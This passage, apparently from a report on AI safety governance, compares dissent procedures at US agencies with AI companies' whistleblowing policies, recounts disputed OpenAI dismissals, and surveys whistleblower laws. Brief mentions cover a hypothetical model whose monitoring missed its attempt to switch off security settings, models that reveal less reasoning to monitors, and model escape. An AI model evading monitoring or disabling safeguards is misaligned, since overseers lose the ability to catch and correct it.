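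An objection that more people examine is harder to keep anonymous, and a careful review may take longer than the time left before the launch. Several US government agencies have faced the same conflicts. *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of their procedures by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a dissent from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. Channels that investigate exist mostly where the disagreements are technical, as they are at AI companies.

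### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. Its staff can refuse to concur with a draft document. Once the agency has settled its position, they can file a differing professional opinion by following the steps in an NRC (2023) directive.

Almost any employee or contractor of the agency may file an objection, normally after trying to settle the matter with managers. The person filing describes the agency's position, their own view, the consequences of ignoring that view, and the alternatives. They also rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and can suggest reviewers.

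A programme manager screens the opinion and may try to broker an agreement. If that fails, the agency appoints a panel, usually of three people, including one from the objector's list. The chair normally comes from another office, and no member should have authority over the objector. The panel and the objector agree on a written summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to answer a weaker version of the objection. The panel should ignore the objector's qualifications and possible motives.

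The panel then issues an advisory report. The head of the office that produced the disputed document usually makes the decision and must give written reasons. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners. Managers are expected to give objectors working time to prepare their case, but objectors must still carry out decisions they opposed.

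Under the 2023 directive, the NRC aimed to finish reviewing an objection within 135 business days and allowed another 77 for an appeal. In March 2026 it cut the 135-day target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Congress had told the agency to keep an objection's effect on schedules proportionate to its safety significance. A new screening tool ranks each issue, and the staff who review it work on nothing else until they finish.

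Mike King, the NRC's executive director, said the reviews would be just as thorough. In two trials of the shorter procedure for draft documents, the agency took an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 in the past. Two trials are little evidence of how the procedure would handle a difficult case. Staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, so it may take years to find out whether the reviews are as thorough.

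Ruth had five working days between her memo and the launch, so even the new timetable is too slow for her. A company that copied the timetable would have to hold the release until the answer arrived. If its head of safety could block a launch for ten working days, most of the review could happen in that time.

### What happened to NRC staff who objected

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for reviewing staff objections is not fully independent of management. *NRC's Decision Making*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a dispute over letting the Palo Verde nuclear plant run with one of its emergency diesel generators out of service. The panel that reviewed the objection included one of the objector's candidates and three members chosen by management, most of whom sided with management. That doesn't show they were biased, since management may have been right. The panel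 also made 18 observations about how the agency had reached its decision, so the objection led to some scrutiny even though it failed.

The NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 people who had filed differing professional opinions and still worked at the agency. Nine replied, and all of them said management had heard their views. Eight thought their panel had been independent and thorough. But the survey left out anyone who had resigned, possibly including the least satisfied.

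Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) covered a much less favourable survey of staff who had raised formal objections. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. Even when a panel considers an objection carefully, the objector's manager can still give them a poor review.

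The NRC's inspector general looked into complaints of this kind and confirmed that several people had received lower ratings just after refusing to concur with a draft, but he couldn't establish that their objections were the reason. An internal study of reprisal, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), reports this finding. It also cites a 2015 survey in which about 62% of staff were willing to use the formal procedures and about 15% were not. Of the unwilling group, 82% (about 12% of all staff) feared negative consequences.

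The study concluded that the data did not establish that reprisal was pervasive. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, argued that the same data proved that staff were afraid to speak. The study's own definition supports him, because it counts the perception of reprisal as a chilling effect whether or not anyone has suffered it. The study found about five reports of reprisal in three years, but this may undercount actual cases, because it found no central record of reports and warned that people who suffer reprisal may not report it.

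When NRC staff asked the commissioners to approve changes to the agency's inspection programme, they attached a colleague's refusal to concur and the decision-maker's response. This practice is useful and takes almost no effort, and an AI company could adopt it by attaching an evaluator's objection to the launch document.

### Formal dissent at NASA

NASA traces its protection of dissenting opinions to the Columbia accident report (NASA, 2013). In 2020, the agency renamed the procedure Formal Dissent (NASA, *NPD 1000.0C*, 2023).

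Slides from NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* set three conditions for a dissent. The objection must have a sound rationale, it must be important enough for higher management to decide, and the objector must ask for it to be recorded and resolved. The slides exclude complaints such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it". Ruth's objection would not qualify if she merely preferred a different set of tests, but it would if she objected that a safety claim was unsupported. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) explains that the grounds for dissent extend beyond safety to mission success and the good of an individual project.

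Under NASA's project rules, the two sides jointly write up the agreed facts, their positions and their recommendations, and present the dispute to the next level of management. The manager's written decision goes into the project's records and to the dissenter, who can appeal further up. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) makes the technical authorities responsible for guiding a dissent through this process, which can end with the agency's administrator. NASA's definition calls for a "timely" review but sets no number of days.

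If Ruth and Harris wrote up the dispute together, they would agree that the team ran five tests and that the monitoring failed one. The manager above them would then only have to decide whether those results support the claim.

NASA says in its slides that many dissents have led to improvements, but this is the agency's own account. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) compared the NRC's procedures with those of other organisations and found that NASA measured its process only through questions in safety culture surveys. Some staff may not have known how to use the dissent process. In 2018 the agency approved a plan to communicate how to escalate a dissent, according to NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018).

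### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that American staff could challenge foreign policy without going through their superiors. The channel is for substantive policy, not personnel complaints. The department's Foreign Affairs Manual makes the Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary of state, responsible for responding. The staff should acknowledge a message within two working days and normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The manual also forbids reprisals against people who use the channel.

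The Wall Street Journal reported that 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul used the channel on 13 July 2021 to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left. They urged the department to speed up its evacuation. Kabul fell on 15 August, nine days before the shorter of the two reply periods would have ended. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told Congress that he had read the message and replied to it, so senior officials can move faster than the manual requires, but a procedure shouldn't depend on their doing so.

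Blinken at first refused to give Congress the message, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissent. The department later let some members read it with personal details removed. So a record that helps the public get an honest account can also make the next objector more cautious.

Dissenters who were protected from formal punishment still faced public hostility. When about 1,000 staff signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, his press secretary said they should "get with the program or they can go". The Project On Government Oversight found few public cases of an agency's dissent channel leading to change, although successful dissents may be less likely to become public than failed ones.

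| Procedure | Who may file | Who answers | Target for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC differing professional opinion | Most employees and contractors | Usually the head of the responsible office, advised by a panel | 11–21 business days since March 2026 |
| NASA Formal Dissent | Members of a project's team | The next level of management, and on appeal up to the administrator | "Timely" |
| State Department Dissent Channel | American staff | The Policy Planning Staff | 30–60 working days |

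### What AI companies have published

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers possible breaches of law or company policy and anything that could create a serious health or safety risk. It allows anonymous reports, forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith, and explains how to escalate a concern. OpenAI has run an anonymous 24-hour reporting line since April 2024. The 2024 version of the policy also barred staff from trying to identify anyone who used the line anonymously.

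*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a public appeal, said that OpenAI was the only major AI company with a public whistleblowing policy and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had none. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, that it had a non-public policy that applied only to its own employees (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025).

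| Company | Full policy public in 2025 | What outsiders could read about raising a safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Scope, reporting routes, anonymity and a ban on retaliation |
| Anthropic | No | Its May 2025 safety framework let staff anonymously report breaches of the framework to the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | No | Google's general code of conduct |
| Meta | No | Meta's general code of conduct |
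| xAI | No | Its statement that a policy existed |

Anthropic also promised in its framework that reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared responsibility for release decisions, could go to a director. General codes of conduct are less suited to objections about deployments because they mostly cover matters such as harassment, bribery and conflicts of interest. A company without a public policy may still have a channel, especially now that California requires large developers to run an anonymous one.

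Later in 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked companies more detailed questions, including whether their policies covered "pressure to compromise safety standards" and credible concerns about conduct that broke no specific rule. That wording would cover a safety team given a job without the resources to do it. Four companies said they protected people who reported in good faith without being certain of a violation. The companies were describing their own policies, and staff would need to see the policies before relying on those protections.

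AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, had given OpenAI detailed comments on the previous version, so it was partly judging how well the company had followed its advice. The ranking also means less because so few competitors had published a policy. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy.

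The appeal to publish policies found that no major AI company released data on how well its channel worked. Without that data, outsiders can't tell how many concerns staff raised, how quickly companies answered them or how often those answers changed a release.

### A misconduct line and a disagreement about evidence

An investigator who receives a misconduct report usually wants to know who did what and whether a rule forbade it. If Ruth reports that five tests are too few, he may close the case after finding that everyone described the tests honestly. He could be right that nobody misbehaved even if the model is unsafe.

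The NRC's differing professional opinion programme takes technical disagreements, while allegations of fraud, misconduct or reprisal go to the inspector general or another investigator. An AI company could similarly send Ruth's objection to technical reviewers and a report about the false claim of twelve tests to its compliance office. If a complaint reaches the wrong office, that office should pass it on without making the objector start again.

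The separation also protects the people being criticised. Harris might be willing to discuss whether 750 runs are enough, but he will probably call a lawyer if someone turns the question into an accusation. The NRC tells objectors to avoid proper names and derogatory remarks in their submissions, which keeps attention on the technical question.

Ruth should keep her protection from punishment when she uses the technical route. If a company protected only reports of misconduct, staff would have a reason to present their disagreements as accusations.

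### When anonymity is thin

A safety employee who leaves her name off a report can still be identified if only three people have seen the logs it cites. If the report also mentions that she asked for more computing time and didn't get it, her manager will know who wrote it. She could leave out these details, but then the reviewers would have less to check.

The dispute over the NRC's reprisal study shows how little data it takes to identify someone. The agency blacked out survey results about people who had filed objections because there were so few of them and some of their names were already public. Lochbaum obtained an uncensored page and said it identified nobody. He also inferred from the percentages that nine people had probably answered one survey. In a later survey, every result was 0% or 100%, so he conceded that only one person might have responded. If so, anyone who knew who that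 was could read the person's answers from the table. The agency's caution was reasonable, but it also kept the public from seeing how objectors said the agency had treated them.

As a compromise, the NRC lets an objector give an unsigned opinion to a manager or the programme manager, who files it for her and relays questions and answers. A panel can then discuss technical details with someone whose name it doesn't know. The NRC warns in its directive that it can't guarantee secrecy, and it sends completely anonymous opinions outside the programme, although Harrison wrote in 2018 that the programme accepted them.

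A small AI team may do better to make objections routine than to make them anonymous. Before each launch, every evaluator, including those who support the release, could write down their strongest remaining doubt. Colleagues would still know who wrote what, but submitting a doubt would no longer mark someone as a troublemaker. An anonymous line would still be useful for reporting retaliation or a false statement.

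### Outside evaluators as recipients

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator whose employer doesn't profit from the release could be a good person to hear a concern that managers have dismissed.

OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors fall well short of a channel for staff, because the assessors can't order the company to answer an employee. Apollo needs confirmation before it publishes what employees tell it, so it can do less with a concern that only one person can support. Its team will leave after four months, so an employee with a later concern may need to find somebody else.

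Staff also need to know what they are allowed to tell the assessors. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October, a cautious colleague might be afraid to do more than answer an assessor's questions. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling staff in writing that they may volunteer safety concerns to an approved assessor without a manager present.

The company could go further and give assessors every formal safety objection, along with the company's answer. The assessors could then publish how many objections staff had made, how many the company had answered before launch and how many had led to a change, without naming anyone. If there were only one or two objections, they would have to wait and combine the counts from several launches, for the same reason the NRC withheld its small survey.

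### Evidence that channels work

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch studied internal reports at American listed companies, using records from a firm that runs reporting systems. Companies whose employees made more reports went on to face fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in total. In a 2018 summary for Harvard Business Review, the researchers reported that companies whose use of these systems was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

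A rise in reports can therefore be good news, because managers may be learning about problems early enough to fix them. But the researchers couldn't assign reporting systems at random, and well-run companies may encourage reports and also get sued less for other reasons. The reports covered ordinary workplace complaints such as harassment and theft, so they are weak evidence about a dispute over an AI evaluation, where the harm may never lead to a lawsuit.

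The number of reports alone is a poor measure of how well a channel works, as the people Harrison interviewed at the NRC broadly agreed. A company can learn more by asking each objector six months later how her work has gone, and by checking whether the risk she described appeared.

Some companies may prefer to assign a devil's advocate to argue against a launch, so that no one has to risk objecting sincerely. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared such role-players with people who sincerely held a minority view. The sincere dissenters prompted the rest of their group to produce more and better ideas than the role-players did. In a related study by Nemeth and other colleagues, a devil's advocate tended to make people think of further support for the view they already held.

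These were short experiments, and the participants weren't deciding whether to release a product. A devil's advocate might still notice a missing test everyone else overlooked. But he can drop the argument when the meeting ends, and his colleagues know it. If Ruth actually believes the monitoring is unsafe, the company would do better to give her the time in the meeting and let her answer the replies.

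## Retaliation, confidentiality and legal protection

Retaliation means punishing someone for raising a concern, by dismissal, demotion, exclusion or financial loss. Suppose a company gives a safety employee time to argue against a launch, answers her in writing, and dismisses her a month later for mishandling confidential information. The dismissal is retaliation if the company used the breach as an excuse to get rid of her, but not if she did mishandle the information and the company would have dismissed anyone else for the same thing. An outsider usually can't tell which happened.

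### Why retaliation is hard to prove

To win a retaliation case, a safety employee generally has to show that she raised a concern the law protects, that the company then harmed her, and that it did so because of the concern. E-mails may establish the first two. The third depends on the company's motive, and the nature of safety work gives the company many other reasons it could cite. Safety staff handle unreleased models, security flaws and test logs, and some talk to outside researchers as part of the job. A company that searches a year of their messages will probably find a broken rule that it can give as its reason.

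The timing of a dismissal is weaker evidence of retaliation for safety evaluators than for most employees. If an accountant reports fraud for the first time in ten years and loses her job a week later, the timing looks suspicious. An evaluator may object to something every month, so almost any dismissal will closely follow an objection.

Comparing Ruth with colleagues who broke the same rule gives better evidence. Suppose ten evaluators at her company used an unapproved messaging app, and four of them had objected to a launch. The company dismisses three of the ten, all objectors. If it had picked the three at random, the chance that all would be objectors is 1 in 30. The company might still have a good explanation, such as that the objectors had sent more sensitive material. But Ruth can't check it, because the company holds the messages and chose whom to investigate.

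Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe OpenAI's disputed dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and her co-authors, who want a stronger law, point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. An employer with a genuine reason for a dismissal also finds it hard to defend itself in public, because the details may expose a colleague or the confidential information it was trying to protect.

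### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested shares, which they had already earned. The agreement also barred people from acknowledging that it existed. Sayidali and colleagues recount that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. Employees who fear losing unvested shares can wait to speak until the shares vest, but waiting would not have protected anyone from this agreement.

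OpenAI backed down after journalists published the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. The first point counts in OpenAI's favour, though a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

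1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or take away vested pay because of it.
2. They would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

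The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let an employee decide for herself that the other processes had failed and that the public needed to know a secret. The signatories tried to limit this by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its board's Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline meets part of the second principle, but the signatories also wanted someone outside the company to receive reports.

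### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024. The reason was "allegedly leaking information", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Aschenbrenner says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

He links his dismissal to an earlier memo in which he warned that OpenAI was not protecting its models and methods well enough against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. He sent the memo to the board after a serious security incident. He says human resources then gave him an official warning for doing so and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* relays his account that the company asked about his views on safety and his team's loyalty in interviews before his dismissal.

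Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. *OpenAI #8* repeats this claim, which rests on his word. If it is accurate, OpenAI would not have fired him over the document alone, and did so because he had warned the board. But an OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and disputed his description of the company's security.

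Aschenbrenner and OpenAI seem to have disagreed about what counted as a secret and who could decide. They may disagree less about the need for secrecy than the word "leak" suggests. Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets more carefully, and he says he checked the document before sharing it.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. In 2025, before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni led an influential paper on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They argued that reading this text was a rare chance to see how a model makes decisions, and that developers should preserve it. Wang was a co-author.

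In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid them. According to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal with him.

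Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He worried that METR would not see enough, while Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property. In a letter that Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published on 9 September, lawmakers cited new reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI may have limited the investigation. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

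On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak, and its security staff called in Wang, Korbak, Balesni and others. The staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

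The three say they never received a written explanation. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ, as do OpenAI's public answers.

| | What the researcher says OpenAI gave as the reason | The researcher's reply | What OpenAI has said publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the only reason |
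| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company intellectual property | The same |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's e-mail | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once | The access itself was not the problem |

OpenAI's answer about Wang is the most puzzling. If her access was not the problem, the company presumably objected to something she did with it, but has not said what. She denies sharing the message's contents with anyone.

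OpenAI first said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and described a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It later told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

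### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

The researchers published their letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies on 8 October. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being the source for The Information and wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers keep talking openly to others in the field. They also wanted written rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

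They went further on social media. Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". He said in a post quoted in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that he thought OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Wang told those still at the company that they could be dismissed next.

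OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) printed in full. They said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas, agreed that preserving monitorability needed an industry-wide commitment, and said the company would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. They gave no details of the breach because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

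thezvi observed that OpenAI would have endorsed the letter's requests whether or not it meant to follow them, so its agreement is weak evidence about why it dismissed the authors. The researchers' denials have a similar weakness, since people who had leaked something would probably deny it too. thezvi also accepted that a company with good reasons might have legal, ethical and practical grounds for keeping them to itself.

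Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. In November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, which counts against that prediction. The agreements don't show why the three lost their jobs. METR also said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from an earlier pilot. Greenblatt, who denies leaking confidential information to The Information, now works for METR.

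Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October and asked him to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they sent 11 sets of questions, due by 13 November, including what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. The twenty members cannot demand documents by letter, but House committees can, and Democrats will control those committees from January after their victory in November's elections.

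Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three after an internal investigation, and that the three had raised safety concerns there. They disagree about whether the three mishandled confidential information and whether their advocacy played a part in the dismissals. Outsiders don't know which information or written rules were involved, what the further breach of trust was, or whether OpenAI kept other employees who had used Signal in the same way. In its note of 9 October, OpenAI did not accuse any of the three of being The Information's source. An independent reviewer with access to the investigation file could answer most of these questions without publishing secrets.

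Their former colleagues don't have those answers either, and have to decide what is safe to say. Korbak says some of them are afraid to speak. That fear could be reasonable even if OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss him, because they have not heard the reason.

### Consulting an evaluator or leaking

Permission to talk to an outside evaluator can cover whom staff may talk to, what subjects they may discuss, which documents they may share and how they may communicate. Staff can easily have some of these permissions without the others.

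"Mishandling sensitive information" could describe either using an unapproved channel or leaking a secret. Suppose a company lets an employee, Ruth, discuss attack logs with a METR contractor, but only on the company's Slack. If she asks him about the logs on Signal, she breaks the rule, but he learns nothing he wasn't entitled to know. If she tells him the design of an unreleased model, she leaks a secret even if she does it on Slack. The company can object to both, but the leak is much more serious.

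One person can also have several roles. Greenblatt was a critic of the industry who had publicly called for an investigation, the author of a proposal about model design, and later a METR contractor reading OpenAI's logs. An employee might have been allowed to talk to him in one of these roles but not in another. A conversation between people who know each other can also easily move from the logs to the next model.

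Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They protect information if someone later steals a phone, but they also delete evidence that could clear the sender and leave investigators to guess what the messages contained. Staff in Ruth's position would do better to use a company channel that keeps a record, even if it is less convenient. The company has to provide one that the evaluator can also use.

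Removing secrets from a document is a sensible precaution, but the author and the company may disagree about what is secret. Aschenbrenner's case was partly about that disagreement. Ruth could ask someone to approve the exact text before she sends it. If the company doesn't set a deadline, the reviewer can block her contact with the evaluator by never replying.

When Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" in October, it told employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures, which it thought especially likely to leak. Employees can follow this rule without guessing, but it would also stop them from explaining to METR why a new architecture might hide a model's reasoning, the kind of danger that worried Korbak, Balesni and Wang. An employee could describe only the effect, for example that the next model will write down far fewer of its steps,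 though a rival might learn something from that too. A company could let one or two named assessors see the design under strict confidentiality and keep the general rule for everyone else.

### Why companies keep secrets

A developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars finding a better way to train a model, and a rival can copy the idea for far less once it knows the idea works. Safety staff have their own reasons to want secrecy. A stolen method could help a less careful company build something dangerous, and a test report may describe how to get past a safeguard that nobody has fixed. Logs can also contain customers' private conversations.

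Espionage is also a real concern. The Free Press Journal reports that a few weeks before the dismissals became public, police had arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. A company that suspects a leak in those circumstances has good reason to investigate quickly, and the obvious people to ask are those who know most about its unreleased models, who will include some of its most outspoken safety researchers.

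None of this requires a company to stop staff from reporting a danger in confidence. Federal trade secret law already protects an employee who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. Ruth can't count on that protection if she suspects no violation.

### One complaint under five laws

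Suppose Ruth tells the chair of the advisory group that five tests are too few. The launch document accurately reports all five, including the one that failed, and she doesn't believe anyone has broken the law. The company then dismisses her. Whether the law protects her depends mainly on where she works and how she described the problem.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it protects | Whether it covers a danger that breaks no law |
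|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic |
| EU whistleblower directive | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, former staff and people who help them report | No, but it covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the AI Act |
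| New York Labor Law, section 740 | In force | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Yes, if it threatens public health or safety |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | In force, broadened in January 2025 | Employees | Yes, if it threatens employees or public health or safety |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed | Current and former employees, and contractors | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly to a specific danger |

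### California

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Ruth is probably a covered employee because her job is to assess the risks of serious incidents. A product manager who read her logs and repeated her complaint might not be covered.

The law protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as an unsupervised cyberattack, help with making a biological weapon, or a model escaping its developer's control. When Ruth decided whether to object, she put the possible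 harm at $500m, half the $1 billion threshold.

Even if the harm were large enough, she would need some reason to think the danger exists, and her complaint is that nobody has found out whether it does. De George's demand for documents raised much the same problem for her. She should therefore start with the failed test, because "The monitoring missed an attempt to switch off security settings, and this model can break into other companies' systems" describes a specific danger in a way that "We needed seven more tests" does not.

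The company's own promises may help Ruth more. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company promised in its framework to run all twelve tests before a release, running only five may break the law, even though Ruth thought of her complaint as a technical disagreement. She should read the framework before she writes her objection, and cite any passage that makes this commitment.

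Protection under SB 53 also depends on who receives the disclosure. The law covers disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The chair of the advisory group would probably qualify. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list. An employee who wants protection should therefore raise a concern with a listed recipient before discussing it with an outside evaluator.

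Developers with annual revenue above $500m must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They have to update whoever made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken. They must also share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though not with any officer or director accused in the report. Ruth would then get an answer, which many anonymous lines never provide. But a monthly update could reach her weeks after the launch, and the law doesn't require the company to delay the launch until she receives it.

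If the company retaliates, Ruth can sue, ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and recover her legal fees if she wins. She first has to show that her protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule would help someone accused of mishandling secrets, because her employer would have to show both that she broke the rules and that it dismisses people for that breach.

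### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of certain European laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. The directive doesn't protect someone who merely thinks a lawful product is too risky. However, its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, and it covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are likely to happen.

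Ruth may therefore have a better claim in Europe than she realises. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. If her model is one of these, she could argue that five tests don't amount to the evaluation the law requires. The company might answer that the Act doesn't specify how many tests to run. Even if she lost that argument, she would still be protected as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe that what she reported was true and covered by the rules.

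Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff may also go straight to a public authority. They are also protected if they go to the press after reporting to an authority and seeing no appropriate action taken, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Once a person shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

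The directive deals with confidentiality more directly than the American laws. People are generally not liable for disclosing information if they reasonably believed they had to disclose it to reveal a breach, and disclosing a trade secret is lawful if it meets the directive's conditions. The directive's main weakness for AI staff is its geographic reach. Each member state applies it through its own law and courts, so an evaluator employed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it against an American employer, even if the model is sold in Paris.

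### New York and Illinois

An evaluator in New York can rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects disclosures to a supervisor or a public body. She must reasonably believe that her employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The section sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so a danger of $500m in harm could qualify. But the danger has to affect health or safety, so her claim would be stronger if the model could disrupt a hospital than if it could only delete a company's files.

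In New York, an employee is normally expected to try to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, with exceptions for emergencies and for reasonable fear that the employer would destroy evidence. Ruth did this when she wrote to the chair. If she wins, the court can order the company to reinstate her and pay her lost wages, and can add punitive damages if the retaliation was malicious. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. As in California, breaking a promise about testing could then be a legal violation that section 740 covers.

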